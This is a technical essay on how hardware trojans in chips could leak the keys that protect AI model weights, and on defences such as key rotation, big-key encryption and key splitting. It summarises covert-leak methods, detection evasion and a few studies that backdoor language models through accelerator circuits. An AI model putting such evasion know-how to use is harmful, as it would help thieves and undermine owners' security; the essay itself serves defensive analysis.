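Antonopoulos, Kapatsori and Makris describe two trojans in more detail in *Security and Trust in the Analog/Mixed-Signal/RF Domain*. One slightly changed the strength of the radio signal, using a single extra transistor in the amplifier and some logic to fetch the key. The other changed the signal's frequency. Both changes stayed within the normal variation between chips, and the receiver was just an oscilloscope with an antenna.

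Standard production tests missed both trojans, but a statistical test found them. The researchers recorded the transmission power of clean circuits and of circuits with each trojan for the same six blocks of data. The raw measurements overlapped, but principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the main patterns in data, clearly separated the groups. The trojan has to change the signal in a regular way for the thief to read the key, and a tester can use that regularity to detect the trojan.

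### Trojans that add almost nothing

Designers of security chips often protect keys against power measurements by masking. The chip splits each secret value x into random shares,

x = x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₃

and no part of the circuit works on all the shares at once, so the chip's average power use doesn't depend on x. This works only if the shares are properly random. Ender, Ghandali and colleagues (2017), in *The First Thorough Side-Channel Hardware Trojan*, built a trojan that spoils the randomness when someone runs the chip at a particular clock speed. The chip still encrypts correctly, but its power use now reveals the key. On an FPGA running PRESENT, they did this without adding or removing a single gate.

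Ghandali, Moos and colleagues (2020), in *Side-Channel Hardware Trojan for Provably-Secure SCA-Protected Implementations*, repeated the experiment on chips manufactured at two process sizes. This time they needed a few extra gates, which added about 0.36% to the area of the cipher circuit. At normal speed, 50 million power recordings from one chip and 80 million from the other showed no leak. When they overclocked the chips, they recovered a four-bit piece of the key from 25 million recordings on one and 40 million on the other.

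The trojan is impressively disguised, because an evaluation laboratory could study the complete design and still approve it. It is less useful for stealing a model because it doesn't send anything, so the thief has to control the chip's clock or voltage and measure its power consumption millions of times. That is feasible with a smartcard on his own desk but very difficult with a server in someone else's building. Ghandali and colleagues recommend that chips monitor their own clock speed and voltage, which would make the attack even harder.

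### Keys the thief can predict

A trojan doesn't have to send a key at all if the thief can work out what it is. In 2013, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, showed how to weaken a random-number generator based on the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Each output of the generator is

r = AES_K(c)

where K and c are secret 128-bit values that the generator keeps changing. The trojan freezes K and all but n bits of c at values the attacker knows. There are then only 2ⁿ possible outputs instead of 2¹²⁸, but they still look random because AES scrambles them so thoroughly.

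The trojan changes the doping, the impurities that determine how silicon conducts, in a few existing transistors, without adding any transistors or wires. This fixes most of the random number generator's internal bits at constant values. With 32 bits left to vary, the output passed NIST's suite of randomness tests. The attacker can also choose the constants so that the generator passes its built-in self-test. Becker and colleagues worked on a chip layout, not a manufactured Intel processor.

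Trying all 2³² outputs takes about four seconds at a billion guesses per second. A 256-bit key is harder to guess because it needs two outputs. If the generator refreshes its state between them, as this one does when demand is low, the attacker has 2⁶⁴ combinations to try. That would take 585 years at the same speed, or seven months with a thousand times the computing power. An attacker who wants 256-bit keys would therefore prefer a smaller n.

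But a smaller n also makes the trojan easier to find. Even with n at 32, a tester who collects a million outputs should see more than 100 repeats, while a sound generator would practically never repeat a 128-bit number. Owners could run this check on any chip that lets software read the generator's output directly.

The thief benefits only if the key he wants came from the weakened generator. An AI system needs random numbers for several keys:

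| Key | Where the random numbers probably come from | What the thief could get by predicting them |
|---|---|---|
| At-rest key and wrapping key | Key-management service or hardware security module | Every copy of the weights under that key |
| Temporary private key for receiving the at-rest key | Host processor | The at-rest key, from a recording of its delivery |
| Processor-to-GPU session keys | Host processor and GPU | One GPU's share of the weights, from a recording of the loading |
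| Memory-encryption key | Host processor | The contents of a copied virtual machine's memory |
| Identity key | The chip or the manufacturer's equipment | The ability to forge attestations |

A trojan in an accelerator could expose the session keys even if the host processor's random-number generator is sound, because an attacker who knows either side's secret number can compute the result of a Diffie-Hellman exchange. The trojan can't make the at-rest key predictable if a key-management service generated that key.

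The temporary private key is a better target, since predicting it can expose the at-rest key instead of one GPU's share of the weights.

Operating systems commonly reduce this risk by combining random numbers from several independent sources, since the result is unpredictable as long as one of them is. A confidential virtual machine depends more on the processor's own generator, because the machine's operator can influence many of the other sources.

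Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014), in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, took apart a chip that used the same principle as Becker and colleagues' change and could tell the types of doping apart with an electron microscope. Becker and colleagues had believed that their change would be practically invisible under a microscope. Inspecting the doping needs up to 16 times as many images as inspecting a metal layer. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, still expect it to be costly and difficult for an entire chip.

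### From cipher circuits to accelerators

These experiments are good evidence that a small circuit can leak a key, but weaker evidence that a thief could get the key out of a data center. Most of the targets were small cipher circuits, and the experimenters had them on a bench with instruments attached. Liu and colleagues leaked a whole key from a manufactured chip, but that chip had its own radio.

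No one appears to have publicly demonstrated a key-leaking trojan on a data-center accelerator. Recent trojans for AI chips mostly have other aims. *HAMLOCK* (2025) splits a backdoor between a model's weights and a small circuit in the accelerator, and *FINN-Tro* (2026) makes a model on a small FPGA less accurate. *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (2026) changes the behavior of a language model running on an FPGA. Its trojan added four logic blocks to about 233,000 and six one-bit memory cells to about 142,000. So a trojan in an AI accelerator can be tiny, but unlike a key-leaking trojan, this one doesn't have to communicate with anyone outside.

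There is no public record of criminals or spies using a trojan to steal a key. Becker and colleagues wrote in 2013 that nobody had reported a hardware trojan in practice. Antonopoulos and colleagues mention several reported backdoors, including one that supposedly kept a Syrian radar from warning of an Israeli attack, but none of these reports describes a chip leaking a key. The lack of reports is only weakly reassuring, because a successful trojan would leave little to report.

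An accelerator's size would help hide a trojan. Becker and colleagues write that comparing a suspect chip's power use with that of a clean one typically reveals only trojans larger than about a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the design. The PRESENT circuit that Ghandali and colleagues used is equivalent to about 5,000 gates, so a 50-gate trojan would be 1% of it. A ten-thousandth of an H100's roughly 80 billion transistors is eight million, so a trojan of a few hundred transistors would be far too small to find this way. But its signal would also be hard to receive, because billions of other transistors would be switching at the same time.

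Newer chips are also harder to inspect. Dorschel and colleagues compared images of chips from four generations, from 90 to 28 nanometers. They found standard building blocks that looked the same but had different functions in every generation, with the most at 28 nanometers. They used these look-alikes to design a backdoor in a small processor. They recommend leaving the look-alikes out of important chips, which designers can do with little overhead.

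If a trojan is already in the design files, defenders have a better chance of finding it before manufacture. *LLM-IFT* (2025) uses a language model to trace where secret data can flow in a design, and it found the path by which a standard benchmark trojan leaks an AES key. This method works even if the trojan would stay inactive in every test, but it can't find a trojan that the foundry adds later.

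### Why a short leak is hard to notice

Most of these trojans leaked continually, which made them easier to study and easier to detect. Perez and Pagliarini acknowledge that a tester could notice the change in power after every encryption, and suggest that a rarer trigger would hide the trojan better. A trojan that needs to send only one key can stay inactive for months.

*Post-Deployment Trust Evaluation in Wireless Cryptographic ICs*, by Jin, Maliuk and Makris, points out that measurements of a finished chip can't detect a trojan that becomes active only later. In *Real-Time Trust Evaluation in Integrated Circuits*, Jin and Sullivan built a trojan that cuts the power to its own circuit, and advanced side-channel tests missed it while it was inactive. The owner therefore has to monitor the chip while it works. Antonopoulos and colleagues describe an on-chip monitor that successfully did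 this for the wireless chips, but those chips leaked the key with every block instead of only once.

There is also a mathematical reason why short messages are easier to hide. It is the square-root law, which *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) and *Total Variation Distance Based Performance Analysis of Covert Communication over AWGN Channels* (2020) both explain. Suppose someone watches a noisy channel for hidden messages, with a probability α of a false alarm and β of missing a real message. Pure guessing gives α + β = 1. A sender who wants to keep the watcher almost that ignorant,

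α + β ≥ 1 − ε

can send at most about c√n bits in n uses of the channel, where c depends on the noise and on how small ε has to be. A message of b bits therefore needs about (b ÷ c)² uses.

If c is 1, for illustration, a 256-bit key needs about 65,000 uses and a terabyte of weights needs 6 × 10²⁵. At a million uses per second, the key takes less than a tenth of a second and the weights take about two trillion years. The weights therefore take about 10²¹ times as long to send covertly as the key, far more than the difference in their lengths would suggest. The law doesn't apply to every channel. In some channels that carry messages in the timing of data, a sender with a suitable secret code can send hidden data at a steady rate.

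A one-off leak is inconvenient for the thief too, because his receiver has to be listening when it happens. If he misses the transmission, he has to wait for another. A trojan that sends the key every hour solves that problem but gives the owner 24 chances a day to detect the leak.

### The receiver

A thief in a data center has to pick out one chip's signal among many others, usually from farther away than in a laboratory, where the experimenter controls the chip and attaches the instruments. *AI-Enabled Covert Channel Detection in RF Receiver Architectures* (Abdelazim, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2026) describes trojans that use physical side channels as a short-range method. Becker and colleagues simulated a doping trojan that leaks an AES key through power use. *CRESS* (2026), a study that rates hardware attacks, notes that exploiting this trojan takes specialized equipment.

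The weakest trojan that Perez and Pagliarini made drew about 20 microwatts, while an H100 can draw 700 watts. If the H100's power use varied randomly by 1%, or seven watts, the receiver would need about 3 × 10¹² measurements per bit, by the averaging formula above. At a million measurements per second, reading a 256-bit key would take about 25 years.

This estimate is very rough. Real variations in power aren't purely random, and the server's voltage regulators would smooth out much of the signal before it reached a distant instrument. But the time needed falls with the square of the signal's strength, so a stronger trojan could leak the key much faster. The more lasting obstacle is getting an instrument close to the right machine. A customer who runs the model on his own premises can do that easily, and a technician might be able to. An outsider would probably need a break-in or a second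 tampered component, such as a power supply, which is a reason to check those parts too.

A trojan that uses the ordinary network doesn't need a nearby receiver. Becker and colleagues describe a processor trojan, built by King and colleagues, that gave an attacker complete control of the processor through one specially made network packet. The attacker could then read all of the processor's memory, which in a host processor could include the at-rest key. Abdelazim and colleagues list a Wi-Fi trojan that hides data in the timing of packets and evades statistical tests meant to detect this. Both methods need a network path between the attacker and the chip, so they would fail in a weight enclave with no outside connection.

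The weakened random-number generator is the most worrying of these trojans for a shielded data center because it needs neither a receiver nor a network path to the chip. The thief still needs to record data that the predictable key protects. The easiest to record is probably the message that delivers the at-rest key, if the key-release service is in another building and sends that message over a network the thief can tap.

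## Changing, multiplying, enlarging and splitting keys

The fourth premise of the key shortcut is that the key is still useful when it reaches the thief. The obvious defense is to change keys often, so that the stolen one no longer works by then. An owner can also use many keys or one enormous key, which gives the trojan more to leak, or divide the key between chips, so that one trojan leaks only part of it. These measures all help against some thieves, but in most practical designs a single chip still ends up holding a short secret that decrypts the weights.

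### Changing the key

Engineers call the regular replacement of keys rotation. If a key of k bits is useful only for a time t, the hidden channel has to carry more than

k ÷ t

bits per second. For a 256-bit key that the owner changes once a year, one bit every 34 hours is enough. Daily changes raise this to one bit every 5.6 minutes and hourly changes to one every 14 seconds. A channel of one bit per second could still leak a whole year's daily keys in 26 hours. To outrun it, the owner would need a new key every 256 seconds, and would have to rewrite each copy of a 1.56-terabyte file at about six gigabytes per second without stopping.

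The formula also overstates the benefit of rotation, because a copy stolen before the change still opens with the old key, which the trojan can store and send later. So t runs until the last copy encrypted under that key is gone, and the owner can't delete the thief's copy. Old backups also extend t, though by less. If an owner changes keys daily but keeps each backup for a year, each key stays useful to a thief for a year.

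Rotation does help when the channel is very slow and the thief does not yet have the encrypted file. If the key changes daily and he can leak only one key a year, he needs a copy of the weights encrypted with that day's key, and the owner may have deleted every such copy.

Some owners rotate only the wrapping key. This is quick because the key-management service only has to re-encrypt the 32-byte at-rest key, but the at-rest key itself doesn't change and still opens everything it did before. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control*, part of its published design for confidential AI, describes a more thorough rotation, in which the model's own key changes and the model's provider registers the new encrypted file, updates the policy for releasing keys and retires the old key. The design also includes an emergency stop on key releases, with a record of who ordered it and why.

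Both procedures are most useful after someone has found a trojan. The owner can then stop releases, remove the chip and change the key, which protects every copy that nobody has stolen yet. If the owner changes the key while the trojan is still in place, the trojan gets the new key the next time the model loads.

Session keys change whenever a server restarts, and NVIDIA also offers rotation within a session on some systems. The August edition of its *Trusted Computing Solutions* release notes (NVIDIA, 2025) lists rotation as unsupported for single Blackwell GPUs and for Hopper's multi-GPU mode. To get new keys in the multi-GPU mode, operators have to shut down the confidential virtual machine and launch it again. Earlier notes listed rotation as missing on Hopper altogether. The available modes have changed since August 2025, and NVIDIA now supports confidential computing across up to eight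 Blackwell GPUs. A user in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* reports that this works with driver version 590. Owners who want rotation can check the release notes for their own driver.

The missing feature matters less here than it might seem. NVIDIA worries that an attacker who collects a huge amount of data encrypted under one AES key has a slightly better chance of breaking the encryption. *Confidential Computing definitions* therefore bases the threshold for rotation on "attacker advantage" rather than time. A trojan leaks the key without breaking any encryption, and the weights cross the link at the start of a session. Changing the key an hour later protects users' later requests, but anyone who recorded the weights being loaded can still decrypt them with the leaked old key.

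Creating a completely new master secret takes more effort because it requires a second handshake. According to NVIDIA's *Secure AI Operations Guide* (2025), the GPU must be reset and wiped before that handshake. The owner then has to load the weights again, which gives a thief who failed to record the first loading another chance. Rotation without a reset presumably derives the new keys from secrets already in the GPU, so a trojan there could derive them too.

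### A key for every piece

An owner can make the secret longer by cutting the file into pieces and giving each piece its own random key. With 256-bit keys, a file of M bytes in pieces of s bytes needs

32 × M ÷ s

bytes of keys. For one terabyte of weights, this gives:

| Size of each piece | Number of keys | Total length of the keys | Time to leak them at 1 bit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole file | 1 | 32 bytes | 4 minutes 16 seconds |
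| 1 gigabyte | 1,000 | 32 kilobytes | 3 days |
| 1 megabyte | 1 million | 32 megabytes | 8 years |
| 1 kilobyte | 1 billion | 32 gigabytes | 8,100 years |
| 32 bytes | 31 billion | 1 terabyte | 250,000 years |

One-megabyte pieces look like a good compromise. The million keys take up 32 megabytes, which is easy to store, and leaking them would take eight years, which is longer than most models stay valuable. But a faster channel, running at one kilobit per second, would leak them in three days. Trojans in a thousand servers could do the same if each server sent a different thousandth of the keys, though the thief would have to receive a thousand signals.

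Having many keys also creates a storage problem for the trojan. It can keep a single key in a few hundred memory cells and send it at any time. A million keys take up 32 megabytes, and storing them would take about 1.5 billion transistors, nearly 2% of an H100. A circuit that large would be easy to find. If the trojan can hold only one kilobyte, or 32 keys, and the server loads the model once a week, collecting a million keys would take 600 years. This estimate assumes that the software erases each key after use and that the trojan can't hide stolen keys in the server's ordinary memory, though a trojan in the host processor might be able to do so.

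All of this depends on the keys being independent. The convenient way to manage a million keys is to compute them from one:

piece keyᵢ = KDF(master key, i)

Using many keys gains nothing if the chip also holds the master key they come from, because the trojan then needs to leak only 32 bytes. The H100's 44 session keys have this weakness, since they all come from the master secret that Gu and colleagues described. Using many keys still helps if the master key stays in the owner's hardware security module and the server receives only piece keys, because nobody can compute the master key from a piece key. A trojan in the security module would still need to leak only the master key.

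Delivering the keys can also reintroduce a short secret. If the key-release service sends the whole 32-megabyte table under one session key, a thief who records the message needs only that session key to read the table. The service could instead carry out a separate key exchange for each piece, which would take less than two minutes for a million pieces at 10,000 exchanges per second. But each exchange needs a fresh random number, and under heavy demand a chip's generator may produce many numbers from one internal state of a few hundred bits. A trojan that leaked that state could then expose many piece keys at once.

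Independent keys have one practical benefit that most of these problems don't affect. If the service gives each server only the keys for its share of the model, one compromised host processor exposes only that share.

### A key as long as the model

The last row of the table describes a one-time pad, a random key exactly as long as the data:

C = P ⊕ K

AES-GCM combines the file with random-looking bytes, as a one-time pad does, but it generates those bytes from a 32-byte key. A one-time pad is random and as long as the file, so there is no short key to steal. Without the pad, the encrypted file reveals only its length, however good the thief's computers or mathematics, because every possible set of weights of that size fits it equally well. Stealing the pad instead of the weights gains the thief nothing, since leaking either takes the same time.

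In effect, the owner has turned one secret file into two, and a thief needs both. The owner can keep them in different buildings, each with its own egress limit. This is strong protection for a few archived copies, but it is awkward for a model in daily use because the pad has to reach every server that loads the weights. The usual way to send a terabyte safely is to encrypt it with a short key, so a thief who records the transfer and leaks that key can decrypt the pad.

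The pad also has to be truly random. If a program generates it from a 256-bit seed, the seed is the real key. And the owner can use each pad only once. Suppose someone encrypts two checkpoints, P₁ and P₂, with the same pad. A thief with both encrypted files can combine them and cancel the pad out:

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂

An attacker who obtains two checkpoints encrypted with the same random data can work out every bit in which they differ, which is a large step towards recovering both. Each new version of the model therefore needs a new terabyte of random data.

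### All-or-nothing transforms

With piece keys, a thief who has leaked half the keys can decrypt half the pieces. Half a model won't run properly, but it may still save him a good deal of training. Brown and colleagues' compression results suggest that models contain a lot of redundancy.

An all-or-nothing transform scrambles a file so that nobody can recover any of it without having all of it. The cryptographer Ronald Rivest proposed the original version in 1997. In outline, it has three steps:

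1. Choose a random key K′ and use it to scramble each block of the file: yᵢ = xᵢ ⊕ E(K′, i).
2. Compute a fingerprint hᵢ from each scrambled block and its position.
3. Add one more block that hides K′ behind all the fingerprints: z = K′ ⊕ h₁ ⊕ h₂ ⊕ … ⊕ hₙ.

Someone with every block can compute all the fingerprints, recover K′ from z and unscramble the file. If a single block is missing, they can't compute its fingerprint, and K′ stays hidden. The transform has no secret key of its own, so it doesn't replace encryption. The owner applies it to the weights, then encrypts the result piece by piece.

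The thief now needs the complete file and all million keys. If an egress limit stretches the download over 100 days and the security team stops it on day 90, the thief can't use any of the data, even with every key. However, one damaged block makes the whole backup unreadable, and a server that needs only a twentieth of the weights has to read all of them unless the owner transforms each share separately.

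A trojan can get around the transform because K′ is short. The chip that reverses the transform has to compute K′, and a trojan in that chip can leak it in another four minutes. The thief can then unscramble whatever pieces he has decrypted, so he is no worse off than he would be without the transform. The transform still works against a thief who has an incomplete file and no trojan in that chip.

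Cryptographers have also applied these transforms to keys, so that someone who learns some bits of the stored key learns nothing about the real one. Alwen, Dodis and Wichs point out in *Leakage-Resilient Public-Key Cryptography in the Bounded-Retrieval Model* that this doesn't cover most malware, because malware can do more than copy some of the bits. A trojan could likewise decode the stored key inside the chip and send out the real 256-bit key.

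### Very large keys

The bounded retrieval model assumes that an attacker can learn anything about a key, including the result of any calculation on it, as long as the leaks total fewer than ℓ bits. The owner makes the key much larger than ℓ. Alwen and colleagues suggest 10 gigabytes as a plausible limit for someone who has hacked into a computer, and 10 megabytes for someone who relies on slow side channels. To keep the system usable, legitimate users must need to read only a small part of the key each time they use it.

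Enlarging keys makes them, like weights, too big to steal. The cryptographer Adi Shamir recommended enlarging secrets in general at a conference in 2013. He wanted Coca-Cola's recipe to fill a terabyte instead of a kilobyte, because undetected malware can send data out only through a very narrow channel.

Bellare, Kane and Rogaway (2016), in *Big-Key Symmetric Encryption*, turned the idea into a practical way to encrypt files. It works as follows:

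1. The owner generates a random key of k bits, for example a terabyte, and stores it on a disk.
2. To encrypt a message, the computer picks a short random number R.
3. It puts R through a hash function, which turns any input into random-looking output, and so gets p positions in the big key, for example 500.
4. It reads the bits at those positions. Together they form a subkey J.
5. It hashes R and J together to get a short key of ordinary length.
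6. It encrypts the message under the short key with an ordinary cipher such as AES, and stores R next to the result.

To decrypt, a computer with the big key uses R to find the same positions and computes the same short key. R doesn't have to be secret, because it is useless without the big key.

The security rests on how well an attacker can guess J when he has already leaked a fraction λ of the big key but didn't know which positions would matter. For a large key, his best chance is about

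2^(−p × w(λ)), where w(λ) = −log₂(1 − H⁻¹(1 − λ))

Here H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x), and H⁻¹(y) is the smaller of the two values of x for which H(x) = y. With λ = 0.1, H(x) must be 0.9, so x is about 0.316 and w about 0.548. For 500 positions, the chance of guessing J is about 2⁻²⁷⁴, lower than the chance of guessing an AES-256 key on the first try. If half the big key has leaked, w falls to 0.168 and the chance rises to 2⁻⁸⁴.

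The formula looks odd because the attacker has a better option than copying a tenth of the key. If he did that, he would have to guess the rest, so he would get 55% of the bits right on average, and his chance of getting all 500 would be about 2⁻⁴³¹. Instead, he can use an error-correcting code to send a rough description of the entire key in the same amount of data. The best such description gets 68.4% of the bits right across the whole key, so his chance of getting all 500 rises to 0.684⁵⁰⁰, or about 2⁻²⁷⁴. Bellare and colleagues proved that this is roughly the best anyone can do. For the same key and leak, the best earlier analysis could guarantee only that his chance was at most about 2⁻⁵.

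The scheme can also be fast. Disks return a whole block of data even when a program wants one bit. In *Defending Against Key Exfiltration*, Bellare and Dai therefore use the entire block. For a 100-gigabyte key with 10 gigabytes leaked, this cuts reads from 271 to 43 at the usual 128-bit security.

### How a trojan avoids the big key

At one bit per second, a trojan would take 25,000 years to leak a key of a tenth of a terabyte. But the trojan's designer can ignore the large key and target step 5, when the computer has worked out a short key and passes it to the circuit that runs AES. A trojan in that circuit can read the short key each time. If the owner encrypted the whole model as one message, those 256 bits decrypt all of it, and the large key makes no difference.

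This doesn't contradict the proof, which assumes that the encryption code is trustworthy and that the leak happens before the attacker sees any encrypted data. Those assumptions are reasonable for the threat Bellare and colleagues had in mind, malware that tries to send out a user's key, but neither holds for a trojan in a chip that decrypts a stored file. Alwen and colleagues state more generally that no ordinary encryption scheme can keep a message secret from someone who can still leak data after the encrypted message exists, because the leak can contain part of the decrypted message.

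Bellare and Dai give the example of a program that hashes an entire big key down to 256 bits and encrypts everything with the result. Malware then has to leak only those 256 bits, however large the original key was. Their own scheme avoids this by computing a new short key for each message, but that doesn't help if there is only one message.

The owner can fix that by treating each megabyte of the model as a separate message with its own R. A terabyte then needs a million short keys, and leaking them all takes eight years again. For the trojan in the AES circuit, the task is the same as with a million independent piece keys. Loading the model takes 43 reads of 512 bytes for each piece, or 43 million reads in total, which take only 43 seconds if the storage can do a million per second.

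Against software attacks, the big key is better than a table of piece keys. At a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, an intruder could send out the 32-megabyte table in under five minutes but would need ten days to send even a tenth of the big key. The big key also acts as a master key that is too long to leak, so the owner doesn't need to protect a short one.

But the owner also has to avoid making the big key's secrecy depend on a short key. An encrypted disk encrypts the big key with a 256-bit key. A confidential virtual machine does the same with its memory, so an operator who copied that memory while the big key was in it would need only the memory-encryption key. A weak random-number generator is just as bad, because if it had only 32 unpredictable bits, like the sabotaged design that Becker and colleagues described but did not build, a thief could regenerate the whole terabyte key from those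 bits.

Changing a large key also introduces a short secret. In the public-key systems designed by Alwen and colleagues, users can refresh their large secret keys as often as they like without telling anyone. The systems stay secure however much an attacker leaks over the years, as long as the amount leaked between refreshes stays under the limit. But each refresh requires a short "master update key", which users have to keep on a separate device that doesn't leak.

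### Big keys for proving identity

Big keys seem better suited to protecting a server's identity than to encrypting its files. Bellare and Dai also improve a login scheme in which the user has a secret key of, say, 100 gigabytes on a USB device. The other side, which has only a short public key, sends a random challenge. The challenge determines which few parts of the secret key the user's computer reads to answer it. In a preliminary test, a login took a few seconds.

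A key-release service could require such an answer in addition to attestation. A thief with a leaked 384-bit identity key could forge the attestation, but he couldn't answer the challenge. Leaking an old answer wouldn't help, because the next challenge uses different parts of the key. He would have to pass the new challenge to the real server and get its answer back before the request timed out, and a slow, one-way hidden channel can't do that.

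No one appears to have proposed this for AI servers. Once the real server has logged in, the service sends it the at-rest key, and a trojan in the host processor can leak that key instead. The login still protects against impostors who never had the at-rest key, and they are the main danger when an identity key leaks.

### Splitting the key between suppliers

An owner who can't trust any single chip can try to make sure that no single chip has enough to open the file. The simplest method is to split the key into two random-looking shares:

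K = K₁ ⊕ K₂

Either share alone reveals nothing about K, so the owner can store them on devices from different suppliers. But the circuit that runs AES needs the whole key, so the shares have to be combined in that chip, where a trojan can leak the key. Splitting protects a key in storage and on the way to the server, but not while a chip is using it.

Two layers of encryption can avoid this:

C = E(K_A, E(K_B, P))

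Chip A removes the outer layer with K_A and passes the result to chip B, which removes the inner one with K_B. Neither chip ever has the other's key, so a thief who has stolen the file needs a trojan in both. The protection comes from having to compromise two suppliers, not from the extra key length, since two keys take only eight and a half minutes to leak at one bit per second.

If each of the two chips independently had a 2% chance of containing the thief's trojan, the chance that both did would be 0.04%. The chances may well not be independent, because competing companies can buy the same design blocks or use the same foundry. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues bases its requirement for two encryption devices on links between buildings on the US National Security Agency's "Rule of Two". It counts suppliers as different if different companies produce the devices. That protects well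 against one company's mistakes or disloyal staff, but an owner worried about hardware trojans should also ask who designed and manufactured the chips inside.

The weak point is the cable between chip A and chip B, where only the inner layer still protects the weights. A thief who can record that traffic needs only the trojan in B, though a short cable in a locked rack is much easier to guard than a link between cities. A more likely mistake is to have software remove both layers on the same host processor, which then has both keys. The key-release service also has to send each key only to its own chip.

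The draft by Thiergart and colleagues leaves a meeting point of this kind in the accelerators inside the buildings, which its two-supplier rule doesn't cover. The draft calls for data to arrive there encrypted from its origin and to become readable only within the accelerator. This keeps a compromised host from reading the data, but it means that one chip, from one supplier, has whatever key decrypts it. The draft also calls for a diverse supply of critical parts where feasible, and for other precautions where the market offers too little choice, as it does for advanced AI accelerators.

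The owner could also split the model. A model that needs three virtual machines could keep some of its layers on servers with Intel processors and the rest on servers with AMD processors, with separate at-rest keys for the two parts. A trojan in one company's processors would then expose only the part of the stored file assigned to those processors. The owner would have to assign the parts the same way in every data center, because a single site that reversed the assignment would send the missing key to the compromised processors. The GPUs may all come from one supplier, but on H100-type servers they never receive the at-rest keys.

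## Where to keep keys: host processor, accelerator or separate security chip

Even if the owner changes, enlarges or splits the keys, some chip usually still holds a short secret that can decrypt the weights. The owner has some choice over which chip, since the at-rest key can go to the host processor, the accelerator, or a separate security chip that does little else. Confidential computing doesn't settle the choice, because it assumes that the chips contain no trojans.

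### What confidential computing promises and excludes

Confidential computing is meant for owners who distrust whoever runs the machine but trust whoever made the chips. In their threat model for the H100, Gu and colleagues assume an attacker who may control the boot firmware, the operating system and the hypervisor, tamper with traffic between the processor and the GPU, replace the GPU's firmware, or pull the GPU out of its slot. They exclude an attacker who opens the chip's package to probe the wires inside, because modern packages are so dense that the attempt would probably ruin the chip. That is a fair reason to ignore someone who has only a finished GPU, but it doesn't apply to someone who added a circuit before the chip was packaged.

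NVIDIA promises that people with privileged access to the host, storage, network or building can't see the weights or the model's keys through normal control of the machine. The promise doesn't cover physical attacks, side channels or a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service. NVIDIA also publishes a table showing what each of seven parties, from the model provider to the end user, is trusted for. The table includes the supplier of the confidential-computing software, but not the company that designs or manufactures the chips. Since every other party depends on the chips, leaving out their maker amounts to trusting it completely.

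Pattern Labs and Anthropic list malicious functions planted at a vendor, in hardware or software, among the risks that come with any confidential system, though they add that some of these risks may be out of scope. They generally advise watching for published flaws, installing patches quickly and, at SL5, employing experts to look for unknown flaws. This works well against mistakes in software, but a patch can't remove a malicious circuit from a chip. They also want the cloud provider to guarantee that the private key behind the hardware's attestations hasn't leaked, but a cloud company that bought its processors from Intel or AMD has little way of knowing whether it has.

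These exclusions are reasonable, since nobody can run a model without trusting some of the computer's chips. The industry's stated aim, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote, is only to stop spying by the machine's operator from being "an economically or logically viable attack". But an owner who needs protection against hardware trojans has to get it some other way.

### Two views of a small secret

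A pessimist would say that encryption replaces a secret of several terabytes, which is hard to move, with a 32-byte secret inside a chip that nobody outside the manufacturer can inspect. There is good evidence that outsiders can't inspect today's accelerators. Gu and colleagues read all 16 megabytes of an H100's control registers, the small memory locations through which software manages the chip. With confidential mode off, about 8% of the 4.2 million reads returned a value other than zero or an error. With it on, only 1,042 reads did, and 99.78% returned zero. The firewall meant to keep out attackers also keeps out inspectors. Gu and colleagues couldn't find out what the 1,042 exposed locations do, and they ask NVIDIA to explain them. They also couldn't establish which of the GPU's security processors carries out attestation, because NVIDIA named one in a talk and a different one in its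 patents.

IAPS likewise warns that secret designs make AI hardware difficult for independent researchers to study. Software is much easier to check. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes services that protect users' prompts with the same kind of hardware. An auditor can compare the fingerprint in the chip's attestation with that of published source code, but nobody can check the circuits that sign the attestation this way.

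An optimist would reply that the thief still has to succeed twice, since he needs both the file and the key. Suppose he has a probability p of stealing a readable copy. If the owner encrypts the copies, he has a probability p′ of stealing an encrypted one, and then a probability q of getting the key. Encryption lowers the risk whenever

p′ × q < p

If the owner guards encrypted copies as carefully as readable ones, p′ = p, and encryption helps unless the thief is certain to get the key. If the owner relaxes and p′ rises from 2% to 20%, encryption helps only if q is below 10%. The pessimist's argument is therefore a reason to keep guarding the encrypted files rather than to stop encrypting them.

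Optimists also argue that a key needs only a small circuit to guard it, which people can check properly, while a terabyte of weights in use needs a very large chip. An owner could keep the key in a simple circuit and use a fast chip with a secret design for the weights.

Some security designs already assume that the fast hardware may be untrustworthy. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the AI-risk nonprofit MIRI, proposes air-gapping such hardware, monitoring it physically and rerunning samples of its work on several different trusted systems. Rerunning the work would catch a chip that computes wrong answers but not one that leaks a key while computing correctly, so the air gap and the monitoring matter more against key theft.

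On today's servers, the pessimistic view seems closer to the truth, because the key that decrypts the stored weights goes to a host processor with billions of transistors. The optimistic view applies to a computer that an owner could build but can't buy ready-made.

### How a chip stores a key

Chips mostly keep permanent secrets in fuses, tiny links that the manufacturer changes once with an electric current and that keep their state without power. NVIDIA stores the GPU's identity key this way. Fuses are cheap and reliable, but the equipment that programs them must be given the secret, and someone who opens the chip may be able to read some types of fuse with a good microscope.

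A chip can also derive a key from physical variation. No two transistors come out of a factory exactly alike, and a circuit called a physical unclonable function (PUF) turns the differences into bits. A common type uses ordinary memory cells. When the power comes on, each cell settles at 0 or 1, and most cells in a given chip settle the same way every time. Some don't, so the chip needs a way to correct errors. At the factory it reads a pattern w, picks a random codeword c from an error-correcting code, and stores

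h = w ⊕ c

At each start it reads a slightly different pattern w′ and computes

h ⊕ w′ = c ⊕ (w ⊕ w′)

This is the codeword c with a few bits flipped. The chip corrects the flipped bits to recover c, calculates w = h ⊕ c, and hashes w into a key. If w is random enough, the stored value h doesn't reveal the key.

A PUF protects well against someone who steals a chip and opens it, because the key doesn't exist while the power is off. The manufacturer also doesn't have to keep a list of keys. But the chip has to compute the key to use it, and a trojan beside that circuit can copy the result as easily as it could copy a key from fuses. The owner also can't choose a PUF's key, so the key serves mainly as an identity key or a wrapping key.

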